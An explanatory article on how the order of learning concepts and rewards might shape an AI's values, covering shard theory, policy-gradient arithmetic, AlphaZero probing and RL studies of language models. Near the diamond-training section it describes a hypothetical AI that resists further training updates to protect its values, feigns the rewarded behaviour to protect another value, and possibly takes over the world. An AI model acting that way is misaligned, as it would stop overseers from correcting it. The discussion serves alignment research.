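# Concepts before reward: how the order of learning limits the values a trained learner can form

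## What it means for reward to attach to a concept

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a signal that follows a behaviour and makes it more likely to recur. Animals learn partly in this way, and engineers train robots and language models similarly. The training gives a learner lasting tendencies to seek some things and avoid others, but it doesn't always seek what its trainers intended. One argument in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) is that this mismatch comes from the order of learning, because a reward can only make a learner care about things it already represents when the reward arrives. If so, trainers might be able to choose which values form by teaching concepts before giving rewards.

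Suppose engineers want a robot to seek diamonds, a case for which some alignment researchers have written a full training story. The engineers put the robot in a room and reward it each time it moves towards a diamond. Its software can distinguish shiny things from dull ones, but not yet diamonds from cut glass. After a few hundred rewards, the robot reliably goes to diamonds. It would go to cut glass just as reliably, but nobody has noticed because there is no glass in the room.

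Both "diamonds" and "shiny things" fit every rewarded episode as descriptions of what the robot has learned to want, but "shiny things" better describes its machinery. If the robot later learns to tell diamonds from glass, perhaps by watching videos of jewellers at work, its attraction might move to diamonds, stay with shiny things or end up divided between them. The details given so far don't determine which.

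Here, a concept is an internal representation that picks out a kind of thing or situation and that the learner can use in prediction or choice. In *Concepts at the Interface*, a philosophical account of human thinking, Shea (2024) distinguishes two things called concepts: the information a person stores about a category, and the representation the person manipulates while thinking. The difference matters for reward because a robot could store many facts about diamonds and still have no representation of "diamond" active when it rolls towards one. The learner's concepts, together with the machinery that predicts what will happen next, make up its world model.

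A value is a learned influence on decisions that steers the learner towards, or away from, what some concept picks out. This is close to how the term is used in shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal about how human values form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes values as influences on decision-making that past reinforcement has formed and that become active in particular contexts. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, instead treats values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, roughly its running estimate of how good a situation is. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that part of what people value lies in how they divide up the possibilities before they weigh them. If Aronowitz is right, teaching a concept is never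 quite neutral, since a learner that sorts the world into diamonds and everything else has already taken a small step towards treating diamonds as special.

Reward is a training signal that makes the computations behind recent behaviour more or less likely to run again. A learner can respond to it for years without having any concept of reward. In the robot's room, shininess is a proxy, a feature that accompanies the intended target during training but may not accompany it later. Credit assignment is the process that determines which of the learner's internal computations a reward strengthens. In CHAI's example, a person's reward centre responds to a friend's smile, and credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or tell a joke.

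### The update rule

In machines, credit assignment has an exact form. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic policy-gradient rule under the name REINFORCE:

change in weights = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network. The learning rate is a small positive number that scales each step. The baseline is the reward the learner ordinarily expects, so the bracket measures how much better or worse than usual the result was. The gradient gives, for every weight, the direction and relative size of the change that would make this action more likely in this situation. It assigns credit, because a weight that has no effect on the action has a gradient of zero and the reward does not change it.

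Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the same rule underlies the reinforcement learning of today's language models, though the credit there can be coarse. Several common algorithms give a whole answer one score and apply it equally to every token (a word or piece of a word), including tokens that had nothing to do with the answer's quality.

Williams works the rule out for a simple unit that adds up its weighted inputs and chooses 1 or 0. With the baseline set to zero, the weight on each input changes by the learning rate × the reward × (the choice minus the probability of choosing 1) × the activity of that input. An inactive input has an activity of zero, so its weight does not change, however large the reward.

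Suppose the robot's decision to approach is such a unit, with one input that responds to shiny things and another that responds to diamonds. The learning rate is 0.1, and both weights start at zero, so the robot approaches half the time. The robot approaches a diamond and receives a reward of 1. If the diamond input does not yet respond to diamonds, the shiny weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and the diamond weight stays at zero. If both inputs respond, both weights rise by 0.05. A working concept of "diamond" therefore gets only as much credit as shininess.

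Now the engineers bring in a sapphire and give the robot a reward of −1 when it approaches. Only the shiny input is active, and its weight falls by just under 0.05, almost back to zero. The robot with a working diamond input keeps its 0.05 in favour of diamonds, while the robot without one is left with almost nothing. Repeating the two lessons equally often will not help the second robot, because the reward and the punishment change the same weight and on average cancel out.

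This toy unit has a single layer of weights, and its inputs are fixed. A modern network has many layers, and the update also changes the weights that produce the inputs to later layers. Repeated reward might then build a diamond detector where none existed, and much of the disagreement about the order of learning is about how readily that happens. Williams proved that the average update never points away from higher expected reward, but this doesn't favour diamonds over shininess in a room where the only shiny object is a diamond, because a robot drawn to shininess and a robot drawn to diamonds get the same reward.

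Reinforcement learning also has a limit on behaviour, which people easily confuse with a limit on concepts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, says that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". This follows fairly directly from the rule, which adjusts the probability of actions the learner has taken. The robot did approach the diamond, so there was an attempt to reinforce, but the robot lacked one of the possible reasons for approaching.

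### Three senses of having a concept

Whether the robot "already represents" diamonds depends on what counts as representing them, and researchers use at least three standards.

By the most generous standard, a learner has a concept if a simple classifier can read it out of the learner's internal state. Researchers record the activity inside a network while it processes diamonds and other objects, then train a small separate program, called a probe, to distinguish diamonds from the other objects using only the recordings. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not depend on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the activity can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

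A stricter standard requires that the learner use the concept in choosing. To test this, researchers have to interfere with the network. One method, described in *Decodability is not Causality* (2026), is to delete the information that a probe has found and check whether behaviour changes. A concept can meet either standard without meeting the other. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, altering the parts of the internal state that stood for the objects flipped the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the corresponding parts, but altering them no longer affected the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a parallel in human vision. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad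 stretches of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people then categorise it.

The remaining standard is whether the learner can state the concept, by naming it, defining it or explaining why something falls under it. Dogs and young infants cannot meet this standard. A language model can meet it easily, for example by defining fairness clearly, even when its choices depend on something else.

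Suppose we change the robot's history slightly, so that the engineers first train it to predict the next frame of a video. Diamonds scatter light differently from glass, so the predictive part of the network comes to register the difference, and a probe can detect it. The part that controls movement still responds only to brightness. The engineers then reward the robot for approaching diamonds and punish it for approaching glass, until it seeks diamonds and ignores glass. Whether the reward attached to a concept the robot already had depends on which standard we choose.

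People who agree on every fact about this robot can still disagree about whether it had the concept before training, because they may use different standards for having one. If having a concept means that a probe can detect it, the robot had it, and the case fits the idea that reward works only on what is already there. If it means using the concept to make choices, the robot lacked it, since none of its choices had ever depended on the difference, and the case is a counterexample. If it means being able to state the concept, the robot lacked it before training and still does, but by that standard a dog that cares about its owner also lacks the concept of what it cares about.

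Defining a concept as something the learner *can* use in prediction or choice is stricter than requiring only that a probe can detect it, and looser than requiring that the learner use it in choosing. The video-trained robot had the concept, because its predictions used it. Information that a probe could detect but the learner could not use would not count. Without some such restriction, every learner with a camera would have the concept, because a powerful enough classifier could pick out diamonds from the raw camera image.

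### Three claims that can come apart

Arguments about the order of learning tend to run together three claims that need separate support.

- **The availability claim:** reward can strengthen only what the learner represents when the reward arrives.
- **The persistence claim:** what reward strengthens early tends to keep its influence later.
- **The steering claim:** trainers can choose which values form by choosing the order in which concepts and rewards come.

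The availability claim could be true while the other two are false. Suppose there are two copies of the robot. One learns to recognise diamonds before it receives any reward. The other receives its rewards first, becomes attracted to shiny things and learns to recognise diamonds afterwards. Both are then trained for a long time in a room that also contains glass and sapphires, where they are rewarded for approaching diamonds and punished for approaching anything else. In the second copy, the weight on shininess shrinks and the weight on diamonds grows, by the same arithmetic as before, until the two copies behave alike. Rewards strengthened only what the robot represented at the time, yet the early attraction does not last, and the engineers gain nothing by teaching the concept first. Path dependence, the degree to which the order of training affects its result, is close to zero.

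The outcome depends on that long corrective training. If the engineers had left out the glass and sapphires, relying on shininess would still have earned full reward, and there might have been little credit left for a concept learned later.

Persistence does not require availability either. Suppose reward can build any necessary detector, and the first one it builds continues to control the learner's behavior. Early rewards would then shape the learner permanently, but teaching it about diamonds beforehand might make no difference.

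The claim that trainers can steer a learner's values by ordering its lessons needs the most support. Even if reward works only on available concepts and its early effects last, a robot that knows about diamonds before its first reward also knows about shininess, and in the worked example the two concepts shared the credit equally. Only the sapphire separated them, and whether the lessons include a sapphire depends on their content, not their order. Trainers would also need a way to tell that the right concept had formed, which again raises the question of what counts as having one.

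### The stages of language-model training

Developers of language models control the order of lessons because they train in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, teaches a model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and on more specialised text. Post-training then shapes behaviour through example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or through rewards that reflect human preferences or automatic checks of correctness. For the largest model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), pretraining covered 15.1 trillion tokens and midtraining about 1.9 trillion. The team then trained five specialist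 versions by reinforcement learning, merged them into one model and finished with fine-tuning on examples.

Reward therefore comes late in training, after the model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The stages can overlap, however. The K2 Team put records of AI agents carrying out tasks into midtraining instead of saving them for post-training, so its model was learning to predict goal-directed behaviour before it received any reward.

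## The view that reward strengthens only what is already represented

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner have given the fullest defence of the availability claim, in a series of 2022 essays on shard theory. In *Shard Theory*, Udell (2022) describes the theory as a research programme to explain how a learner's rewards shape the values it ends up with, in both humans and machines. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2023), introduced it as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with how a person learns within one lifetime.

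The theory starts with people and makes three assumptions about the brain. First, most of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, begins with more or less random fine wiring and has to learn its contents. Second, the brain learns to predict its sensory input through self-supervised learning, which needs no reward. Third, the brain does reinforcement learning, using inborn circuits that release reward for fairly simple things such as sweetness. Pope and Turner call these circuits "crude" and think that human values grew out of them.

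### A baby and a juice pouch

Pope and Turner's main example is a hungry baby who happens to grab a pouch of juice and sip from it. The taste of sugar sets off an inborn reward circuit, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to the sip. A young baby has few computations to strengthen. She can register a pouch in front of her and move her arm, so she acquires something close to a reflex to reach for the pouch when it is in view. Juice behind her doesn't affect what she does, because on this account nothing in her brain yet represents juice she can't see.

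Meanwhile her brain keeps learning to predict what she will see next, and builds a rough model of the room that lets her represent a pouch as being behind her. One day she turns round, sees the pouch, and her old reflex makes her drink. This time the reward strengthens a longer chain, which includes the thought of the juice behind her and the decision to turn. After enough repetitions, the thought alone makes her turn round. Once she can predict the results of her own movements, the same process strengthens plans she expects to end in juice.

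Pope and Turner use the term "juice shard" for all the influences that juice rewards have left behind. Several shards can be active at once, and they describe each as "bidding" for plans, which means only that an active shard makes the kind of plan that led to its reward before more likely. If remembering juice has tended to end in a plan to get some, the baby will come to remember it at useful moments. In CHAI's example, a friend's smile leaves a friendship shard in the same way.

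The reward circuit in this story responds to sugar on the tongue, not to juice pouches. The baby comes to value the pouches anyway because she represented the pouch when the sugar arrived. A baby with different concepts might have come to value something else after the same sip.

Under the availability claim, though, a concept can still become part of a shard if it forms after reward has begun. The baby was rewarded before she could represent hidden juice, and her early reflex helped the later concept enter the shard, since without the reflex she might have turned round and ignored the pouch. The account requires only that a concept be active on some of the occasions when reward arrives, and a baby who gets juice every day has many such occasions. If trainers can keep giving rewards in the same way, teaching the concept first might save time without changing which value forms.

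Pope and Turner offer the theory as a conjecture about mechanism. One of them has also accepted that it rules out few patterns of values, since a great many could result from some history of rewards, and has suggested testing the theory's assumptions instead.

### Learned concepts and the genome

Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that evolution could not build most values in directly. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. They expect it to learn a concept of a tree, but before training they can't tell which parts of the network will carry that concept, or in what form. They therefore can't write a program in advance that reads the number of trees off the network's internal state and turns it into a reward.

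Turner thinks the human genome is in the same position with a concept like death. The concept probably forms in the cortex, in a place that varies from person to person, so genes cannot hardwire a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone thinks about death. The same reasoning would rule out inborn detectors for thoughts about one's own family, seeking power or cheating on a partner. It still allows detectors that work directly on sensory input. For example, the nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places, so genes could build a detector for cute faces there and connect it to reward.

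Genes could wire a circuit to the concept of a person if concepts formed in the same places relative to one another in every brain, with that concept always a certain distance beyond the areas that detect shapes. Turner argues against this proposal by pointing to people blind from birth, whose brains divide up the work so differently that such a circuit would not connect to their concept of a person. If concern for others depended on the circuit, blind people would lack that concern, but they do not lack it.

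Turner estimated a 4% chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events, then revised the estimate to 8% and, by late August 2022, to 3%. In October 2024 Turner raised it to 30% because of gradient routing, a training method that can confine what a network learns from chosen data to chosen parts of the network. If engineers can fix roughly where a concept will form, genes might be able to do so as well.

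The argument is about what can trigger a reward, whereas the availability claim is about what a reward can strengthen. They are connected because, if genes cannot locate the concept of death, an inborn reward circuit has to respond to something simpler, such as pain. Something else then has to link the concept to the reward. Credit assignment can do this without needing the concept's location, because it works inside the brain on whatever is active at the time, so the concept only has to exist and be active.

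The main objection comes from behaviour genetics. Researchers compare identical and non-identical twins to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people that is associated with differences in their genes. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. Average heritability was 0.49, and the family people grew up in typically had a negligible effect. Political, religious and moral attitudes are moderately heritable too. Miller adds that heritability often rises between childhood and adulthood, whereas it ought to fall if genes set up a simple reward system before birth and experience did the rest.

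Miller also thinks the inaccessibility argument misunderstands evolution. Genes that build a slightly better heart spread through a population without any process that scans the finished heart, and Miller sees no reason why genes that produce a fear of death should be different.

In the online discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Pope and Turner replied that shard theory is about how genes influence values and predicts no particular level of heritability. Their rough guess was that a typical trait is about 50% heritable. Turner agreed that evolution has made people afraid when death seems likely, but denied that genes can specify a circuit that detects the thought of death. When a reader raised the heritability of political attitudes, Turner compared them to mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution probably never hard-coded it. Genes could affect that ability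 by adjusting how well learning works in the brain regions that usually end up doing mathematics.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose account of the brain informs shard theory, explained the rise with age in a similar way. A person's inborn reward system might make authoritarian ideas appealing, but a sheltered child may never encounter them. As an adult, that person probably will, and will then find them attractive.

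These replies seem right. A gene that slightly changes how rewarding company or novelty feels could show up in a twin study just as a gene for a finished political attitude would. But then twin studies don't support shard theory either, and its "crude" reward circuits must be rich enough to push people with similar genes towards similar politics. Miller also pointed out that animals reliably evolve to keep track of predators, mates and kin, and concluded that the details of brain development can't constrain evolution much. Turner doubted that this evidence could distinguish a world where evolution can select for abstract fears directly from one where it has to work indirectly.

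A later reviewer argued more specifically that Turner's essay had overlooked the older brain circuits that regulate the body. These circuits evolved long before the cortex, which learns partly by predicting their signals. The cortex's concepts would then be tied to these circuits from the start, an idea close to Byrnes's view that inborn signals guide learning. Turner conceded that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the connection extends to abstract concepts.

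Some critics doubt that much of shard theory is new. Charlie Steiner, another participant in the discussion with Miller, called it "mostly a sexy name" for Byrnes's picture of drives in the brain, with some suggestive language and claims about AI added. One of the theory's authors agreed that it "inherits an enormous amount" from Byrnes. This doesn't make the theory false, but it does mean that when Byrnes and the shard theorists agree about the brain, their views don't count as two independent judgements.

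### The diamond training story

The diamond-seeking robot comes from Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), which applies shard theory to a machine. Turner chose diamonds to avoid saying what people ought to want. The story counts as a success if the AI values diamonds and makes a great many of them, even though it also takes over the world and kills everyone. Turner acknowledges that the details are invented. The aim was to find out whether any step looks impossible.

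Training begins with self-supervised learning on a very large dataset that contains more about diamonds than usual. This gives the network a world model, which Turner expects to include the concept "diamond". This expectation rests partly on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that different learners in the same world tend to form many of the same concepts.

The network then learns to control a robot by copying human behaviour, first in simulation and later in the real world. In some of the examples, people approach diamonds because they want them. Copying these examples also encourages the network to represent diamonds, and it means that the robot will sometimes approach one before receiving any reward, so reward can then reinforce those attempts.

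Next, the engineers start to reward the robot for approaching diamonds. This step depends on the availability claim. Many different changes to the weights would make the robot approach diamonds more often, but Turner expects the update to favour simple rules built from what the robot senses and the concepts it already has, such as "if diamond seen, then move towards it". Support for this comes from research on the neural tangent kernel, which describes mathematically how easily small changes in a network's weights produce different changes in its behaviour. After training, the easiest changes tend to be those that build on what the network has already learned.

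Turner's claim is weaker than saying that reward can strengthen *only* what the learner represents. Turner writes about what the update "probably" favours, which leaves open that enough reward could build something new. Turner also doesn't treat having a concept as sufficient, and suggests putting the label "diamond" under each diamond so that the network's diamond concept responds more strongly and gets more of the credit. This would work as intended in Williams's simple unit, where an input that is twice as active gets twice as much credit.

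Since the robot also has concepts such as "shiny" and "gem", the engineers have to separate them from "diamond". They replace the diamond with other things and penalise the robot for approaching. Turner lists six scenes, most of which count against some mistaken rule:

| In front of the robot | Reward for approaching | Rule it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond | Positive | None |
| A sapphire | Negative | Go to gems |
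| Nothing | None | None |
| Five chairs | Negative | Go to objects |
| A white shiny object that isn't a diamond | Negative | Go to shiny things |
| A small object that isn't a diamond | Negative | Go to small things |

Ideally, the engineers would also look inside the network to find out which concepts a diamond activates, and adjust the scenes until only "diamond" separates the rewarded approaches from the penalised ones. This step also depends on the availability claim, because the contrasts can't pick out "diamond" in a network that has no concept of it. But, as with the sapphire in the earlier example, the contrasts select "diamond" over "shiny", not the order of the lessons. Turner thinks the occasional mistaken reward would do little damage. It might leave a weak habit, such as turning round near walls, but the robot can have other shards as long as the diamond shard is powerful.

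Turner also relies on the robot not yet knowing that engineers are training it. Without that knowledge, it can't approach diamonds as a trick to protect some other value. It begins to think about reward only when it starts to model its own training, and by then the diamond shard is in place. Turner therefore expects the robot to come to value reward itself, but only fairly weakly.

This looks like the most fragile use of the availability claim in the story. A network trained on a lot of human writing would probably have concepts of reward and training before it moved a robot, so the step would work only if those concepts stayed inactive while the robot learned to approach diamonds.

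Once the diamond shard has formed, the rest of the story is about keeping it, and relies mainly on the persistence claim. The engineers set harder and harder tasks, including mazes and simulated games of chess, all of which end with a reward near a diamond. They also offer the robot a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, and reward it for gambling, so that it learns to go for more diamonds on average. Meanwhile, the network keeps learning to predict and acquires more advanced concepts, some of which might fit the rewarded situations as well as "diamond" does. Turner argues that they won't replace it, because the diamond shard already leads the robot to the reward, and so the reward keeps strengthening that shard. Turner calls this "job security" for the diamond concept.

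Williams's unit roughly illustrates how this could work. When the robot approached half the time in the earlier example, a reward of 1 raised the weight on each active input by 0.05. Once the robot approaches 99% of the time, the same reward raises it by only 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The weight on a concept learned late therefore grows a fiftieth as much from each reward as the weight on a concept learned early.

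The same arithmetic would protect an attraction to shininess equally well if the robot had learned that first. It would also slow correction. If the robot still approaches 99% of the time and receives a reward of −1 for doing so, the weights on the active inputs fall by only 0.001. Repeated penalties would still weaken the attraction, and each would have a larger effect as approaching became less likely, lowering the weights by 0.05 once the robot approached half the time. The diamond concept is secure in Turner's story partly because the engineers never stop rewarding the robot for reaching diamonds.

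One commenter on Turner's post identified path dependence as the assumption it relies on most, and was unsure that it holds for large networks. Each update moves the weights less in a larger network, so the order of lessons might matter less. But large networks usually train on more data, which could restore the effect. The commenter also noted that a single update strengthens every input that would have helped, with no obvious preference for a shard that is already successful, and found it too good to be true that the quirks of training would be exactly what alignment needs. Turner replied that effective learning algorithms may well have convenient properties, especially if some humans already have them.

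Eventually the AI can think about its own training, and it predicts that further updates could make it care less about diamonds. That would lead to fewer diamonds, so it takes steps to prevent the change, such as going back to an earlier copy of itself if its values drift. After that, whether the value persists depends more on the AI's choices than on the update rule. But the diamond shard has to survive until that point, and some critics think that grading the AI's behaviour would displace it first.

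Turner leaves several questions open. Shard theory might not fit AI systems, the diamond concept might not form, and a shard might not form around it. Other shards might remove the diamond shard once the AI can change itself. The AI's picture of itself could also change so much that its values no longer apply as before. "Being near diamonds" makes sense for a robot, but its meaning is less clear for an AI that finds out it is running on a server farm.

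The questions about forming the concept and the shard seem the easiest to study, because they arise early in training, when the system is still weak. Turner expects small systems to be a fair guide to large ones on these questions, and cites experiments in which networks of different designs learned to classify the same images in a similar order. He also expects human values to be harder to instil than a value for diamonds. Even in 2022, he thought language modelling was a more likely route to general AI than training a robot by reward.

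### Inferring values and forming them

In a separate line of research, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) make a claim that sounds much like Pope and Turner's. They write in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that what a person "is even capable of valuing" depends on the concepts the person is using. But in their experiments, they study an observer who tries to work out someone else's values.

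The observer uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and looks for the rewards that would explain it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of rewards R, given the path a person took, is

P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R) × P(R)

To calculate P(path | R), the standard method assumes that the person planned the path with a full and correct understanding of the surroundings. Rane and colleagues drop this assumption. Their observer estimates the rewards together with C, the person's possibly simplified picture of the surroundings:

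P(R, C | path) ∝ P(path | R, C) × P(R, C)

They illustrate the difference with Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She could reach the bakery's courtyard by walking through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know it is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she likes fast food.

In the experiment, simulated walkers crossed small grid mazes containing a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks. Some blocks had a lighter-coloured notch that a walker could pass through. Some walkers ignored the notches and treated the whole block as a wall. One of them preferred the pink goal but could reach it in only one of three mazes, and went to the yellow goal in the other two. The standard observer confidently concluded that this walker preferred yellow. The observer that also considered what the walker understood correctly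 concluded that it preferred pink.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the difficult case, 70% correctly inferred a preference for pink, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three cases. People's judgements correlated at 0.97 with the new observer's and 0.76 with the standard observer's, though four cases are very few for a correlation. The researchers had also told the new observer exactly which feature a walker might overlook, and real situations contain far more features.

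They give a formula for how costly such mistakes can be. If an observer learns how to act by watching someone with a different picture of the world, the resulting loss in performance can be at most

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

Here R_max is the size of the largest reward, and D is the largest difference between what an action really does and what the person thinks it does. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The fraction is 90 times R_max when γ is 0.9, and 9,900 times R_max when γ is 0.99. The largest possible loss therefore grows very quickly as planning extends further ahead, though it is a poor guide to the typical loss.

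None of this tests the availability claim. The standard observer could represent notches, but it wrongly assumed that the walker represented them too. The walker's preference for pink was complete before the observer saw anything, and the walker's ignorance of notches changed its route but not that preference. The observer had a false belief, which a few more paths could correct. By contrast, when reward changes a learner's weights, the update creates the value. There is no finished value to be right or wrong about, so a robot that comes to like shiny things has not made a mistake about what it likes.

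Rane and colleagues' result matters more for the people who give the rewards than for the learner. Suppose engineers use the standard observer to infer what Alice wants and then reward a robot for fetching it. Even if the robot had perfect concepts of bakeries, courtyards and unlocked doors, it would still learn to bring her fast food.

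## The view that reward builds the concepts it needs

In Pope and Turner's account, prediction supplies a learner's concepts and reward determines which of them it comes to care about. The opposing view is that reward also supplies concepts, so it could produce a concept of diamonds in a robot that had none.

### How reward changes a network's features

Unlike Williams's simple unit, a modern network has both an encoder and a decision layer. The encoder turns raw input into features, which are internal signals that respond to particular patterns. The decision layer weighs these features and chooses an action. The policy-gradient rule adjusts the weights in both parts.

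Suppose the robot has a single feature, which adds together the brightness and the coloured flashes its camera detects. A diamond gives off these flashes as it turns.

feature = a × brightness + b × flashes

The decision layer multiplies this feature by a weight v, and the robot is more likely to approach when the result is higher. With the baseline at zero, the rule gives these changes after each choice:

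change in v = learning rate × reward × (choice − probability of approaching) × feature

change in b = learning rate × reward × (choice − probability of approaching) × v × flashes

The change in a is the same as the change in b, with brightness in place of flashes.

At first a is 1, b is 0 and v is 0.5, so the robot tends to approach bright things and its feature does not respond to flashes. Diamonds and glass are equally bright, and it approaches each about 62% of the time. When it approaches a diamond, it receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a and b both rise by 0.1 × 1 × 0.38 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.019. When it then approaches some glass, it receives −1, which lowers a by about as much as it rose. But b stays the same, because glass gives off no flashes. The feature now responds slightly more to diamonds than to glass, and a few hundred repetitions would turn it into a working diamond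 detector. Nobody taught the robot the difference beforehand, but its training had to include glass, because nothing else lowered a.

The factor v in the last formula limits how much reward can change b. If v had been 0.05, b would have risen by only 0.0024, about an eighth as much. If v had been zero, b would not have changed at all. Reward changes a feature to the extent that the learner already uses it in deciding, so the diamond detector develops from the brightness detector in small steps. In a deeper network, a concept may depend on several layers of intermediate features, and reward can improve each one only through the later features that already use it. A concept that helps only once all its parts exist could take a very long time to form this way.

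Taken strictly, then, the availability claim is false for a network whose encoder can change, but a weaker version holds. A single reward can only adjust what the learner is already using, and it takes many rewards to produce a concept far from anything the learner had before. A concept taught in advance has a head start, which may be large, but reward could still build a concept that competes with it.

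### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The best-known example of a network that formed concepts in this way is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network started with random weights and was not trained on any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined copies of the network saved during a million training steps. The encoder is a shared stack of twenty layers. Two smaller parts use its features, one to predict the result of the game and the other to propose moves.

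The researchers treated a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a chess position, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how safe the king is. They took many of these rules from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept, layer and saved copy of the network, they trained a simple probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested it on positions not used in training. Each probe could use only a small part of its layer. As controls, the researchers trained some probes directly on the board and others to predict random numbers. If a probe works better on an inner layer than on the board, this suggests that the network has partly computed the concept.

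Many concepts passed this test. Early in training, probes could recover almost nothing of Stockfish's overall score for a position. They began to recover it after about 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps, probes of the middle layers could explain more than 75% of its variation. Many other concepts began to be readable at around 32,000 steps. The network also came to represent whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. A second training run produced a similar timetable.

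McGrath and colleagues also tested which concepts best predicted the network's own evaluation of a position. Material, roughly the value of the pieces each side has left, began to matter at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and the mobility of the pieces followed from about 32,000. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the study's authors, noticed much the same order in games between successive versions before he saw the measurements. He found that the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it evaluated material better, and that the next version evaluated king safety better. One might expect this order if later concepts grow out of earlier ones, but the study does not show that king safety grew out of material.

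The researchers acknowledge that their probes, like other probes, can pick up something that merely accompanies a concept. The probes also failed on some concepts, especially ones about pawns. Similar training did not always lead to similar preferences. After the opening moves of the Ruy Lopez, the networks from two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two strongly preferred a different reply. Chess theory considers the two replies about equally good, so a reward for winning would do little to push the networks toward the same one.

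A later paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a search of AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts missing from human games. The researchers kept only those they could teach to another AI agent, then made puzzles from them for four of the world's top grandmasters to study. These concepts can't have come from human data, because AlphaZero never trained on any.

However, AlphaZero is weaker evidence about reward than it first appears. The results of games were its only outside feedback, but for every position in its training data, its network learned to predict the result and to match the move probabilities that a search through hundreds of simulated continuations had produced. This gave the network much more information than a robot gets from one reward, and much of the training resembles prediction.

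Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) argue in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* that reward alone is not enough to build representations when a learner's current observations leave out something it needs to know. For example, writing a note brings no reward until the learner reads it much later, so credit assignment rarely strengthens the habit. They also point out that engineers routinely add other training objectives to shape a network's representations. This suggests that engineers seldom rely on reward to build concepts, though it doesn't show that reward can't build them.

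### New abilities in language models

Researchers who study language models mostly ask whether reinforcement learning gives the models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often. Abilities differ from concepts, but a model that gains no new abilities from reinforcement learning probably gains few new concepts either.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reward adds nothing fundamentally new. They studied training in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The base model should catch up with the trained model as k grows if reward only makes existing solutions more frequent, but should stay behind at every k if reward creates abilities.

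The base models did catch up, and then overtook the trained ones, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. In another experiment, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while success within 256 attempts fell.

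Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's working on 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one raised its success at every number of attempts. A small, more recent test in *What Broke & Why* had a similar result to the main experiments. Reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered its success within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.

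When a model's training data includes much of the internet, it is hard to tell what the model could already do. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on artificial rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might shorten "ae" to "c", and another "bc" to "a". Pretraining contained only chains of these single steps. The researchers then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the correct final letter, and gave no credit for the steps in between. The harder problems needed more single steps than would fit in the 256-token output limit, so to solve them the model had to find shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

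The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, although it had trained on only the three easier levels. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check that the model's shortcuts were valid. Shortcuts that combined several consecutive steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by 12,500 they were more common than single steps. An existing language model showed the same pattern when the team rewarded it for simplifying logic circuits.

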